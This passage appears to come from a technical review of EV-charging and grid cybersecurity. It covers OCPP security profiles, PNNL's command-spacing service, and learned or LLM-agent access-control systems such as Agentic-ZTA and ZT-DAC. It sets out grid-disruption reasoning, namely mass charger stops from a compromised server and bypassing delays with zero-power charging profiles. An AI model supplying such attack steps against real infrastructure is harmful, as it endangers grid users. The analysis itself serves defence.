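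Löw and colleagues found a higher share in Germany, using data from December 2025. They grouped about 41,000 CCS charging points by operator and manufacturer, tested a few stations in the larger groups, and assumed that the rest of each group had the same settings. The tested groups covered 51.9% of the points, and 27.4% of those offered TLS. The assumption held in every group they checked, but the check used only 16 stations they tested from three operators and 25 from the earlier study.

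Both results show that most of the stations covered lacked TLS, but they do not establish a trend because the countries and sampling methods differ. A car that refused unencrypted connections would be unable to charge at nearly three-quarters of the German charging points covered, and each refusal would be a false denial for a paying driver.

The German study also found that most of the hardware can use TLS, and that stations from the same manufacturer differed only in whether the operator had configured it and installed certificates. A car also has to recognise the authority behind a station's certificate, so carmakers and operators have to agree on which authorities to accept. In the United States, the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation's *Cybersecurity for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* describes field tests of the certificate systems that Plug and Charge would need in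 order to work across brands.

### The three OCPP security profiles

A charging station connects to its operator's server using OCPP, which has three security profiles. The Open Charge Alliance, which maintains the protocol, explains them in its *OCPP Security Operations Guide* (2026).

In profile 1, the station sends a password over an unencrypted connection, and the server does not prove its identity. The guide forbids using this profile on untrusted networks. Some operators run it inside a VPN, but then a stolen SIM card or a configuration error can expose the server and possibly every station on the network. The attack on the Polish heat plant exploited this kind of dependence on a private network.

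Profile 2 adds TLS. The server presents a certificate, and the station sends a password of at least 16 characters through the encrypted connection. The station has to store the password in a usable form, so a thief who opens the cabinet may be able to read it. If every station has a different password, the thief can impersonate only that station.

In profile 3, the station also has its own certificate and private key. There is no password to guess, and a tamper-resistant chip can make the key hard to extract. The Open Charge Alliance strongly recommends this profile, but certification for OCPP 2.x requires only profile 2. For the older version 1.6, security tests became part of the core certification in October 2025. Before that they were a separate certification, so a station certified earlier may never have undergone them.

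The rules also protect against an attack like the one on the car's request for TLS. After a station has connected with a higher profile, it must delete its saved settings for lower ones, so an attacker who interrupts the connection cannot make the station fall back to a weaker profile.

A station with the wrong time may accept an expired certificate or reject a valid one. It cannot get the time from its operator's server over OCPP, because it has to check the server's certificate before it connects. The guide therefore advises setting the station's clock from a separate secure source first. It also advises against installing the long list of certificate authorities that web browsers recognise, because a break-in at one of them could endanger every station with that list. In *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in EV Charging*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, Rodine (2026) discusses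 a trust list of authorities specifically for charging networks.

The guide reports security flaws in 34 stations, but not how many stations use each profile. The data come from a hacking competition and from tests by ElaadNL, a research centre owned by Dutch grid operators. Not every station was tested for every flaw. Of 25 stations, 13 came from the factory with a password that was not unique, and 5 of 15 did not check TLS certificates properly (counts converted from percentages). A station with the second flaw might connect to an impostor's server even under profile 3. The sample is probably worse than the market as a whole because it includes competition entries with published flaws.

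### After the server has authenticated

Even a perfect implementation of profile 3 only verifies which server is connected. That server can then use every function of the station, because OCPP has no separate roles. The Open Charge Alliance wants to restrict some functions, including firmware updates and switching power at many stations at once.

Some operators also route their traffic through another company's server or through an energy manager at the site. These systems have the same rights as the operator's own server. An intruder who took over the server of a company hired to analyse charging data could stop every charger whose traffic passes through it.

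For now, the guide recommends assigning roles to staff in the operator's own software and logging the use of critical functions. This protects against a stolen employee account, but not against an intruder who controls the server or an intermediate system, because they can bypass the staff software and suppress the logs. A station could instead require critical commands to carry a signature from a key kept outside the server. The guide calls this the only real solution for such cases, but says it is very complex.

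The remaining links have a similar limitation. Roaming partners often use the Open Charge Point Interface protocol, in which each company includes a secret token in its requests. The token identifies the company, but the mobility operator still relies on the charge point operator to report the right card and amount of energy. Grid operators often send requests through OpenADR, a protocol in which both sides can present certificates. The charge point operator then translates the request into OCPP commands, so the station has no proof that an order to reduce power came from the grid operator.

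### What happens when 10,000 chargers stop

Assume that one operator's server controls 10,000 chargers, each supplying a car with 7 kW in the early evening. Together they draw

10,000 × 7 kW = 70,000 kW = 70 MW.

An intruder on the server orders all 10,000 active chargers to stop, and their 70 MW of demand disappears within seconds. If only one charger in five had a car charging, the intruder would need 50,000 chargers for the same effect.

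The consequences depend on the size of the grid. When load disappears, generators briefly produce more power than customers use, and the frequency rises. The initial rate is roughly

rate = f × ΔP / (2E),

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost load and E the energy stored in the spinning generators. Take an island grid with 2,000 MW of generators running, each storing four seconds' worth of its full output. E is then 8,000 megajoules, and at 50 Hz the frequency starts rising by 50 × 70 / 16,000, or about 0.22 Hz per second. The island's operator would need other equipment to respond quickly. On a continental grid with 300,000 MW of similar generators, the rate is about 0.0015 Hz per second, which is negligible.

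Local effects can occur with far fewer chargers. Twenty fast chargers at 350 kW draw 7 MW, as much as 1,000 of the smaller ones, and may all be on the same local line. Carroll, Edwards and Chang (2024), in *Motivation and Design of the OCPP Security Service*, cite a scenario from Idaho National Laboratory in which an inattentive employee ends charging at several stations, and the voltage rises so quickly that protective devices may trip and cut off other customers. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes how a compromised charging server could lead to control of a whole fleet and disruption of the grid.

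One defence is to have each charger wait a random time before it obeys a remote start or stop command. With delays of up to ten minutes, the 70 MW would fall by about 7 MW per minute. The delay has to be built into the charger, and the server must not be able to disable the delay.

### Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's OCPP Security Service

Carroll and colleagues, at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), designed a service that spaces out such commands from outside the charger. They had found that existing Zero Trust products could block unauthorised connections to a charger but did not examine the OCPP messages on authorised ones. The inattentive employee in the Idaho scenario would have passed all of those products' checks.

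The PNNL service is a policy enforcement point between the station and the operator's server. It can run in the cloud or on a gateway near the station. The operator either configures the station to connect to the service or has the network redirect the traffic. Each charger gets an isolated connection, so an intruder who takes over one cannot use the service to reach the others.

When a charger connects, the service checks whether another connection is already using the same identifier. If so, it closes the new connection, which makes it harder for an attacker to impersonate a charger that is online. The check could also cause a false denial if a genuine charger loses its mobile signal and reconnects before the service notices. The Open Charge Alliance discusses the same problem for operators' servers and suggests either testing whether the old connection still works or accepting both briefly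 and then closing one.

The service then applies six written rules to the messages:

- A message from the server must carry a digital signature.
- The message must have the correct OCPP format.
- The sender must be allowed to send that type of message. A charger may not order a firmware update, for example.
- A reply must match an earlier request.
- The contents must follow the OCPP standard.
- An order to update firmware must include a signing certificate, which OCPP leaves optional.

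If a message breaks a rule, the service returns an error, drops the message or closes the connection, depending on the rule.

An intruder in full control of the server could satisfy all six, since the server can sign whatever it sends. In the next step, the service protects against mass switching by holding commands to start or stop charging and releasing them gradually. Carroll and colleagues give the example of two commands every ten seconds. At that rate, a mass stop would take about 100 seconds at a site with 20 chargers. For 10,000 chargers behind a single service, it would take nearly 14 hours, which is far too slow for normal operation. But if those chargers were spread across 500 sites of 20, each with its own service, they would all still stop in about 100 seconds. Local services can therefore protect a local line, but the grid still needs a fleet-wide limit, as with the aggregator's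 batteries.

Holding commands also makes the server's records less reliable, because the service reports a command to the server as successful before the charger has received it. The server may therefore list a session as finished while the car is still charging.

The March 2024 version implemented the six rules and the delays for start and stop commands. It did not yet restrict charging profiles, the OCPP instructions that set how much power a charger may supply. An intruder could therefore avoid the delay by sending every charger a limit of zero. PNNL also planned to prevent chargers from bypassing the service and to add TLS. Without TLS, the service cannot inspect the encrypted traffic of security profiles 2 and 3 on its own. The report gives no test results, so the rate of false denials and the added delay for ordinary commands are unknown.

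### The University of Bradford framework

The PNNL service relies entirely on written rules, while a University of Bradford framework uses machine learning in the access decision. The framework, described in *AI-driven zero trust and blockchain framework for secure electric vehicle infrastructure* (Daah, Fallot and Konur, 2026), combines identity management, learned models that assess risk, and a blockchain, a shared record designed to make later changes detectable.

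The framework uses three kinds of model. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees trained on labelled examples. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct data, and a large reconstruction error suggests unusual behaviour. An isolation forest flags cases that are easy to separate from the rest. The training data contained 50,000 examples of legitimate and hostile behaviour. The framework addresses threats such as replayed messages, false identities, attempts to gain extra privileges and attacks that involve a false location.

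Besides raising alarms, the models send risk scores to smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain and enforce the access decision. A wrong score can therefore directly block a legitimate session. The blockchain also records decisions for later audit, and a distributed file store holds the evidence.

Daah and colleagues tested the framework in a simulation with batches of 10,000 charging sessions. More than 95% of its access decisions were correct, and the rates of false grants and false denials were each about 3%. They judged the extra delay acceptable for real-time use.

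A 3% error rate would be a problem on a real network, where attacks are presumably rare. If 10 of 10,000 sessions were attacks, the framework would stop nine or ten of them but also block about 300 legitimate sessions, so roughly 97% of the sessions it blocked would be legitimate. The blockchain would record these mistakes but not prevent them. The service provider still manages the system centrally, which weakens the case for using a blockchain instead of an ordinary signed log with a copy held by an outside auditor.

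### Why laboratory accuracy may not carry over

Researchers have reported much higher accuracy for models that detect attacks on charging networks. Bean and Manias (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure*, reviewed the data used in 21 such studies. Ten used the same public dataset, CICEVSE2024, and five used simulations made for the study. Three others used general network-attack datasets that included no charging equipment, and reported accuracies of 98% to nearly 100%.

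Results on CICEVSE2024 vary widely. One model in the review reached 99.8% on measurements of processor activity, while several reached about 97% on network traffic. *VAE-XGBoost* (Asim, 2026) reports 88.75% for a model that beat two common alternatives on the same dataset. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different parts of the data and had the models distinguish different sets of attacks.

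The dataset is a larger problem. It comes from two small test setups with one charger each, and the network recordings from one of them contain no normal traffic. The accuracy of a model trained only on those recordings is therefore a poor measure of how often it would wrongly deny access. The attacks in the network data are mainly floods of traffic and scans for weaknesses, which produce conspicuous patterns that a model can learn easily, whereas an intruder with the operator's password would produce connections that look ordinary.

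The traffic is also encrypted, so the dataset does not show the contents of OCPP messages. A model trained on it cannot learn to distinguish a normal stop command from a malicious one. Bean and Manias want larger test networks and data that include message contents. They cite *A Novel OCPP-Centric Hybrid Testbed and Dataset for EV Charging Infrastructure*, by Odimegwu, Sayed and colleagues, as a start. Its dataset focuses on OCPP 1.6, so a model trained on it may need retraining for networks that use version 2.x.

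The review includes studies of attacks that switch many chargers on and off to destabilise the grid. One study combined charging data from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec with simulated attacks, and its model detected them with 99.4% accuracy. But real networks also carry legitimate commands to many chargers at once, such as a grid operator's request to reduce load during an emergency. If the training data contain no such events, the model may mistake the request for an attack and block it.

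## Choosing what the learned model may decide

A designer has to decide what a model's output may do before deciding how accurate the model must be, because the same error can have different consequences. For example, a model on a charging network might classify a grid operator's emergency request to reduce load as an attack. If the model can only raise an alert, someone in the control room can dismiss it, and the chargers still reduce their load. If the model can block commands, the chargers keep drawing power during the emergency.

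The table sets out six possible roles, from the least authority to the most.

| Role | Inputs | Output | Harm of an error | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose rules offline | Old access logs, existing permissions, policy documents | Draft rules for a person to review | A bad rule that passes review affects every later request | Live requests never wait for the model |
| Raise alerts | Live requests and traffic | A message to staff | Wasted time or a missed attack | Cannot block a legitimate command |
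| Supply one attribute to a rule | Recent behaviour of a user or device | A value such as "unusual" | Depends on how the rule uses the value | Engineers can limit the effect for each command |
| Demand extra authentication | The request and its circumstances | A demand for a second proof of identity | Delay, or a false denial if the requester cannot respond | Most legitimate users can resolve the problem themselves |
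| Veto a request the rules allow | The request and its circumstances | Consent or refusal | False denials | Can stop an intruder who satisfies every rule |
| Decide alone | All available facts about the requester and resource | Permission or refusal | False denials and false grants | Nobody has to write rules |

### Proposing rules from past records

A policy mining program searches past access decisions for rules that would reproduce them. If a utility's logs show installers changing inverter settings only from registered laptops and only on weekdays, the program might propose a rule requiring both. An engineer should keep the laptop condition and delete the weekday condition, which reflects the installers' working week and would block an urgent repair on a Sunday.

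Logs also have gaps and errors that the program cannot detect. Logs from a year without a blackout contain no restart after one, so the proposed rules may omit permissions that operators need only then. If an intruder was active during the logging period, the rules may permit the intruder's connections.

Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) compared their own system with two rule-mining programs in *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*. The mined rules rarely granted forbidden access, but they were far too strict. One program's rules allowed between 20% and 85% of legitimate requests, depending on the dataset, and the other's never allowed more than about 25%. A utility that enforced such rules without reviewing them would soon have to switch them off.

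Human review can catch these faults before they affect anyone. The Department of War's list of activities requires it for changes to the rules that divide a control network into small segments. Office systems may apply basic changes automatically, but OT systems must queue each proposed change and notify a person to approve or reject it.

A model can also help engineers check existing rules. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2025), a taxonomy by Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, describes a method from NIST that trains a random forest on a set of access rules. If the model cannot reproduce all of them, some rules may contradict each other.

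### Alerts and the Pentagon's provision on behaviour

An alerting model compares live activity with normal behaviour and notifies staff of exceptions. The request still goes through, but an alert can help because intruders often explore a network before they do damage. In Poland, the attackers began scanning the private mobile network 11 days before the turbine stopped, which would have left time to act on a warning.

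Alerts can also cover changes to the access rules. The taxonomy describes P-DIFF, a system that learns from access logs who normally gets access to what and reports changes in that pattern. In tests on five real systems, including Wikipedia, it detected 86% to 100% of policy changes, and 89% of its reports were correct. Staff can tolerate one false report in nine if policy changes are rare.

Activity 1.6.1, a target-level activity on the Department of War's list, requires owners to install behaviour analytics software, which looks for anomalies in what users and devices do, and tools that record user activity. The products must be specific to OT, cover people and machines as appropriate, and work with the service that issues credentials. The activity also requires that "configured actions prioritize safety, reliability, and resilience".

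This wording rules out simply copying an office setting that locks an account after any odd behaviour. But blocking a suspicious command may either protect a turbine from an intruder or prevent an operator from saving it, and the activity gives no method for deciding which action is safe.

Other activities on the list require owners to assess the risk of deviations from normal behaviour and use the results in access rules. Owners must also set up enforcement checks that use behaviour analytics, so alerts alone would not satisfy the whole list. Tools that automate incident response must keep a person in the loop to prevent risk to life or to the mission. An activity that mentions machine learning is an advanced goal and requires owners only to evaluate machine learning or an equivalent. A system with hand-set thresholds for unusual behaviour could therefore satisfy 1.6.1.

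### Supplying an attribute or asking for more proof

A model has slightly more authority when a written rule uses its output. In the rule for the factory battery, one condition refuses any order from a requester with a threat flag. If a model sets that flag, it has in effect a veto. An engineer can give it less power by having it supply a score u for unusual behaviour, from 0 to 1, which changes only the power limit:

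limit = 40 kW if u < 0.8, and 10 kW otherwise.

A legitimate aggregator with a wrongly high score could still discharge the battery at 10 kW. An intruder with the same score who controlled 10,000 such batteries could shift only 100 MW instead of 400 MW. The rule for reading measurements could ignore the score.

The engineer also has to choose what the rule does when no score arrives. If a missing score counts as normal, an intruder can remove the lower limit by crashing the model. If it counts as unusual, every failure of the model cuts the fleet to a quarter of its power.

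Alternatively, the model can trigger a request for more proof. A technician who logs in at an unusual hour might have to confirm the login with a hardware key. If the model was wrong, the technician loses a minute. But the extra check can become a false denial if the technician left the key at home, or if the check needs a phone signal that the substation lacks.

Extra authentication does not suit automated requests. The aggregator's server cannot press a security key, and a second certificate stored on the same server would prove little, because an intruder on the server could use both certificates. A person at the aggregator could confirm an unusual order over a separate channel, but not if the battery receives a new order every four seconds. Extra authentication therefore fits rare actions by people, such as changing the settings of a protection relay.

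### How the rules and the model combine

Let R be 1 if the written rules allow a request and 0 if they forbid it. Let M be 1 if the model approves the request and 0 if it does not, and let A be the final decision. With a model that only raises alerts, A = R. The remaining options are:

- **Veto:** A = R × M. Both must approve.
- **Extra authentication:** A = R × max(M, C), where C is 1 if the requester passes the extra check.
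- **Either may allow:** A = max(R, M).
- **Replacement:** A = M.

With a veto or extra authentication, R = 0 always gives A = 0, so the model cannot grant anything the rules forbid. With the last two formulas, a request with R = 0 and M = 1 gets through, so a homeowner could issue voltage settings for the grid if the model approved. Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose the veto for ZT-DAC, their laboratory system for DERs, in which a request must satisfy both the rules and a learned trust score.

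A veto increases false denials. Suppose the rules wrongly deny a share d₁ of legitimate requests, the model wrongly denies a share d₂, and both wrongly deny a share b. With a veto, the total is

d = d₁ + d₂ − b.

Because b cannot exceed d₁ or d₂, the combined system denies at least as many legitimate requests as the stricter of its two parts. An illegitimate request gets through only if both parts miss it, so the rate of false grants is at most the lower of the two parts' rates. If approval from either part is enough, false denials fall to the share b, but false grants are at least as common as with the more lenient part alone.

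For example, suppose a system receives 10,000 legitimate requests and 10 from intruders. The rules wrongly deny 0.1% of the legitimate requests and allow 20% of the intruders' requests. The model wrongly denies 2% of the legitimate requests and allows 10% of the intruders' requests. If the system requires extra authentication, 5% of legitimate requesters fail it and 30% of intruders pass. These rates are invented, and the results below assume independent errors.

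| Combination | Expected false denials | Expected false grants |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 10 | 2 |
| Rules, with extra authentication if the model objects | 20 | 0.7 |
| Veto: both must approve | 210 | 0.2 |
| Either may allow | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Model only | 200 | 1 |

The veto stops most of the intruders who satisfy the rules, but it blocks 200 more legitimate requests than the rules do. Extra authentication stops fewer intruders but adds only 10 false denials.

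The model alone grants fewer illegitimate requests than the rules alone, but its mistakes are harder to correct. If a rule lets an intruder in, an engineer can find and tighten it, whereas the cause of a model's mistake may be spread over thousands of parameters. The model may also grant a request that no role should ever make.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the rules and the model both use the same device-health record and it is wrong, both may deny a healthy device or admit an infected one. A veto then adds fewer false denials than in the example, but it also stops fewer intruders.

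A designer can also blend the two verdicts into one score. If α is the weight of the rules, m the model's score between 0 and 1, and τ the threshold, the system grants access when

αR + (1 − α)m ≥ τ.

When the rules forbid a request, its score can still reach 1 − α, where α is the weight of the rules, so the model can override them if 1 − α is at least the threshold τ. With a threshold of 0.7, the model can override the rules if their weight is 0.3 or less. If the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, the model can veto a request that the rules allow but cannot override a refusal. If the weight is 0.7 or more, the model has no influence on the decision. A utility should therefore ask a supplier for the weights and the threshold, since "combines rules with AI" describes all three cases.

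### Different powers over different commands

One model can have different roles for different requests. A veto suits requests that can wait. If the model wrongly blocks a firmware update, a person can review it and install it the next day. Malicious firmware can disable a controller for much longer than a day, as it did at the Polish wind farms.

A grid operator's order to reduce load in an emergency cannot wait for a review, so the model should only raise an alert. Fixed limits on how fast a whole fleet may change its load can provide protection without any assessment of the order. If a routine battery order gets a suspicious score, lowering the power limit is a reasonable response. Protection trips should not depend on a model at all, because they cannot wait for any check.

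### From boosted classifiers to deep learning

Researchers have mostly studied the two ends of this range. *Machine Learning in Access Control* divides the field into "ML assisted" systems, which help people create and maintain rules, and "ML based" systems, in which a model replaces the rules. The earliest work it found dates from 2006, when one system used a classifier to decide whether to admit a user based on the password and time of login.

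Zhou, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic fine-grained access control in SCADA by machine learning*, brought the idea to industrial control. Their models assign roles to users from fixed and changing facts about the users and devices. According to the taxonomy, the researchers first used a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, but gave no detailed results for it. They then tried AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple classifiers, giving more weight each time to the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes into a result.

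AdaBoost was tested on a dataset for detecting intrusions in SCADA systems. Recognising an attack in network traffic is a different task from giving a technician the right role, so good results on this data would not show that AdaBoost assigns the right roles. A wrong role can also do more damage than a single wrong access decision, because the access rules apply it to every request the user makes.

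Fragkos, Johnson and Tsiropoulou (2022) applied offline deep reinforcement learning to roles in smart-grid applications. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. On a live grid, it would have to block or allow real commands to find out what happens. The offline version learns from recorded decisions instead, but the records show only the consequences of the decisions people made, not what would have happened if they had allowed a request they refused. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who cite this work as a predecessor that did not use Zero Trust, plan to use reinforcement learning to adapt their access policy.

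Nobi and colleagues went furthest in replacing rules. Their approach, deep-learning access control, feeds raw facts about a user and a resource, such as the date an employee joined and records of earlier access, into a neural network. The network calculates a probability for each operation, such as reading or writing, and the system allows the operation if its probability exceeds 0.5.

They tested three versions on eight synthetic datasets and two from Amazon, with 20% of each set aside for testing. On most of the balanced datasets, the network wrongly granted fewer than 5% of the requests it should have denied and allowed more than 95% of legitimate ones. It did worse on the Amazon data, granting too many requests in the dataset where 93% of the recorded decisions were grants and denying too many in the one where about 75% were denials. A utility's log would probably resemble the first Amazon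 dataset, because nearly all its recorded commands come from authorised staff and systems.

Nobi and colleagues compared their network with mined rules and other learned models, but not with rules written by an engineer. For the more complex synthetic datasets, they also generated the correct answers from up to 13 facts about each user and resource and hid all but eight from the programs. This reasonably imitates an organisation with incomplete records, but it provides little evidence about a utility that writes its own table of roles and knows which facts the table uses.

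They also tried two methods of explaining the network's decisions. The first estimates how much each input contributed. To test it, they replaced the most influential inputs in 4,581 denied requests with values from an approved request. Replacing one input turned about 5% of the denials into grants, and replacing two turned about a third. The second method trains a decision tree to imitate the network, which produces readable rules. The tree only approximates the network, so an auditor who checks it is not checking the rules that the system follows.

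Changing a permission is harder in a learned model than in written rules. To stop installers from editing one setting, an administrator has to train the network further, which may disturb permissions unrelated to installers. Later work has concentrated on this problem. The taxonomy describes a 2025 method that removes the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. *Optimizing Machine Learning Based Access Control Administration Through Data Distillation* (2025) also addresses the problem, with a technique for condensing training data.

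Nobi and colleagues suggest two options instead of replacing traditional access control immediately. A network could monitor requests in the background, or an organisation could settle disagreements between the network and the rules in favour of the rules. The second option gives A = R in the notation above, so the network would learn from the disagreements but have no influence on access.

Nobi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) released a first survey of the field as a preprint, and the taxonomy followed in July 2025 at SACMAT, a conference on access control. The taxonomy lists 12 papers on models that decide access or on how to maintain and attack such models. None has a power grid as its stated application. One of the listed systems is a random forest by Liu and colleagues, which reached 92.6% accuracy on Amazon data and took about 0.115 seconds per decision. That would be fast enough for an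 operator's command but too slow for automatic exchanges between substation devices.

The taxonomy also notes that testing a model on unseen data cannot reveal all its wrong decisions, whereas engineers have established methods for verifying written rules. *Adaptive authorization through transformer-based learning* (Sinha, 2025) still lists scarce real-world data and inconsistent comparisons among the main obstacles.

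### Agentic-ZTA: language models as the policy engine

The more recent *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) gives the decision to language models. Its policy engine is built from several agents, which are programs where a language model reasons about a task and can call other software to act. The testbed simulates a military coalition's network of drones, ground sensors and command servers, and includes no grid equipment.

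When a request arrives, an orchestrating agent chooses which specialists to consult. It starts with core agents, which check identity, certificates and signs of attack. Any of them can refuse the request outright. If none does, the orchestrator consults supporting agents, which check matters such as the condition of the device, its activity logs and the access policy. Each specialist looks up the written policies most relevant to the request and returns a trust score s and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1. An ordinary formula then combines the answers:

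T = (c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + … + cₙ).

The system grants access if T reaches the threshold for the resource's network zone. Roy and colleagues give 0.70 as an example for a low-sensitivity zone and use 0.85 for a classified network.

The agent that checks the access policy is only a supporting agent, so its score is just one term in T, an average weighted by confidence. In the paper's main example, a drone requests permission to write to a shared data store. Four agents give the request a score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so T = 1. If the policy agent, which has a confidence of 0.95, had instead given a score of 0 because the policy forbids the action, T would be 2.35 / 3.30, or about 0.71, which is enough for the less sensitive zone. With eight equally confident agents, one score of 0 and seven scores of 1 give a T of 0.875, which is enough even for the classified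 network.

The identity agent might still refuse such a request, and in one test the average blocked a drone that asked for too much access. But the formula does not guarantee a refusal, whereas a written rule with a veto would.

Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can block access but can never grant it alone. Their argument does not cover the orchestrator, which selects the specialist agents and carries out the decision. The orchestrator did not call the certificate agent for the drone's request, so that agent could not block it. All the agents run on the same language model, Llama 3.1, with different instructions, so a weakness in that model could affect every check. Roy and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could manipulate the agents.

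### What the agents achieved on 160 requests

For the main test, Roy and colleagues generated 80 requests that the system should allow and 80 that it should deny. The agents decided 95% of them correctly, with three false grants and five false denials. All 80 legitimate requests came with a valid certificate, a verified second login factor, current patches and no sign of tampering, so none of the five false denials involved a doubtful case.

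The rows of the printed results table add up to 78 illegitimate and 82 legitimate requests, instead of 80 of each. The two counts of correct decisions, 75 and 77, were probably swapped, since exchanging them restores the 80/80 split and produces the precision and recall that the paper reports. The accuracy is 95% either way.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the same policies as plain if-then rules. The rules made no errors on the 160 requests and took 0.7 milliseconds per decision. The illegitimate requests had faults that the rules covered, such as outdated patches or a failed login factor, so the perfect score is unsurprising and does not mean that written rules would catch every real intruder.

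The agents took about 46 seconds to refuse a request with a copied certificate and 80 seconds to refuse a hostile version of the drone's request. Approving the legitimate version took longest, at 134 seconds, because an approval needs both rounds of checks. That is nearly 270 times the half second allowed for an operator's command.

The system handled only about one request every two minutes, and sending more at once hardly increased that rate. Fifty simultaneous requests took 82 minutes. The design also rechecks every open session every ten minutes, so five or six sessions would leave no capacity for new requests.

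Much of the delay probably comes from the hardware, since the model ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. The model, Llama 3.1, also dates from 2024. Its speed and accuracy here are therefore poor guides to what a current model on suitable hardware could do. But a much faster system would still need to show an advantage over rules that take less than a millisecond.

After refusing a request, the orchestrator can also revoke the requester's certificate and isolate its session without human approval. On a grid, one false denial could then shut out an aggregator's server, and with it the whole fleet, until someone issued a new certificate. Activity 1.6.1 would require an owner to put safety and reliability first when configuring this kind of action.

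### The case for agents despite the results

Roy and colleagues give five reasons to use agents anyway: automation, autonomous decisions, explanations for operators, the ability to handle new threats, and faster policy changes.

The first two arguments are nearly the same. Both rest on the idea that an agent can assess a request by itself, whereas a rule engine needs an administrator to write each rule. But the agents in the test also relied on written policies. The policies for the copied certificate had explicit conditions, priorities and outcomes, much like rules in Open Policy Agent. Someone had to write them, and a rule engine could also have enforced them without human involvement.

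A more practical benefit is that an agent can explain to a technician in plain language why it refused a request and which policy it used. A rule engine can log the exact condition that failed, though the entry may be hard to read during a night-time repair. A language model could translate that entry without having any power over the decision. This would also avoid the risk that an agent gives a plausible reason that did not determine its answer.

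Policy changes can be quick. When Roy and colleagues changed a data-sharing policy, the agents' decision changed without retraining. A rule engine can also load a new rule or an updated record without retraining, and its administrator can first test the change on old requests to see which decisions differ. Agents must find the new policy before they can apply it. In a test with seven policies, the search ranked the right one first for six of seven descriptions and second for the other. A utility may have thousands of policies, many of them similar, and an agent that does not retrieve the relevant one decides without it.

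The argument about new threats is the strongest, because a rule covers only what its author anticipated. An agent might notice that a technician with valid credentials is changing relay settings at six substations in an order that makes no sense for maintenance. The experiment provides no evidence that agents can do this, since the rules already caught every illegitimate request in the test. A better experiment would include attacks that satisfy all the rules, as well as unusual but legitimate work such as storm repairs. It could give the agents only a veto, or only the power to call a person, and count how many attacks they catch for each legitimate command they delay.

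## Training a trust score: a worked example

ZT-DAC, Iowa State University's access check for DERs, lets a learned model deny requests that the written rules allow. Chandrasekaran and colleagues published the design in November 2026 with its formula, weights and error counts, so a reader can follow one request through the system and recalculate most of the results.

### From request to decision

When the aggregator orders the factory battery to discharge at 40 kW, the gateway first looks for the requester on an access control list, which keeps out unknown identities. The rule stage then checks the role, resource, device, certificate and threat flag, as in the sample rule for this battery. It also calculates a trust score from the requester's recent behaviour. The learned stage predicts a separate trust score. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the firewall lets the order through only if both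 are at least 85.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compiled the role table from earlier guidance on DERs. Of its nine roles, only the grid operator, the aggregator and the distribution system operator, which manages the local network, may act on the grid. Some of the others have security duties. For example, a manufacturer patches firmware on request, and a service provider manages access control.

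The table also lists how each party normally connects. A residential owner uses a local link such as Wi-Fi, while a grid operator uses DNP3 or another standard protocol. A residential owner's request over DNP3 would therefore be suspicious. However, the published data fields do not include the connection, so neither score can take it into account.

### How a late hour can block a request

The rule stage calculates its trust score from four risks:

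S = 0.30 × request rate + 0.30 × recent denials + 0.20 × hour + 0.20 × address reputation

trust score = 100 × (1 − S)

A risk of 0 means nothing is unusual, and a risk of 1 is the worst case. The request rate is how often the requester has been sending requests, and address reputation is the risk attached to the requester's network address. Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose the weights themselves and note that a utility can adjust them.

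Suppose a grid operator sends a command at the most suspicious hour of the night, and the other three risks are 0. The score is

100 × (1 − 0.20) = 80,

which is below 85. The rule stage refuses the command even though the operator has the right role, a healthy device and a valid certificate.

This calculation assumes the hour risk can reach 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the four risks as normalised, which usually means a range from 0 to 1, but they do not publish how they convert an hour into a risk. If the worst hour had a risk of only 0.7, the score would be 86 and the command would pass.

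On the same assumption, any of the four risks can block a request by itself:

| Risk | Weight | Score if only this risk is at its maximum | Level above which it blocks a request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request rate | 0.30 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Recent denials | 0.30 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Hour | 0.20 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Address reputation | 0.20 | 80 | 0.75 |

The total risk may not exceed 0.15, so strength in one input can hardly make up for weakness in another. Changing the weights would not solve this problem at a threshold of 85. The four weights add up to 1, so at least one must be 0.25 or more, and that risk alone could pull the score down to 75 or lower. To prevent any single risk from blocking a request, a utility would need a threshold of at most 75 with equal weights, or at most 70 with the published ones.

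Moderate risks can also add up. An engineer might log in over a mobile connection at 3 a.m. during a storm and reconnect one battery after another. Suppose the request rate has a risk of 0.4, the hour 0.5 and the address 0.2, none of which would block the engineer on its own. Together they give an S of 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.26 and a score of 74.

NIST's Zero Trust publication suggests a milder response to unusual hours. In Rose and colleagues' example, an accountant opens the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognisable location, and the system may raise an alert and require stronger proof of identity. They also want a separate threshold for each resource, whereas ZT-DAC uses 85 for every request, from viewing security events to dispatching a fleet of batteries.

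### Choosing the inputs

The dataset for the learned stage has 12 published fields. Ten describe the request: the requester's identifier and role, the action, the resource, the hour, the address reputation, and four fields for the device's health and firmware. The other two are the correct decision and a trust score. The system derives the request rate and recent denials from the stream of requests.

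Chandrasekaran and colleagues selected inputs with the Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It helps find duplicates, such as a device's health recorded once as a word and once as a number, but it can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. Suppose trust is low both just before and just after midnight. These hours are at opposite ends of the 0 to 23 scale, so their effects cancel out and the correlation may be close to zero. An engineer can avoid this by replacing the hour with its distance from the requester's usual working hours. The researchers still found that odd hours strongly influenced the predictions in ZT-DAC.

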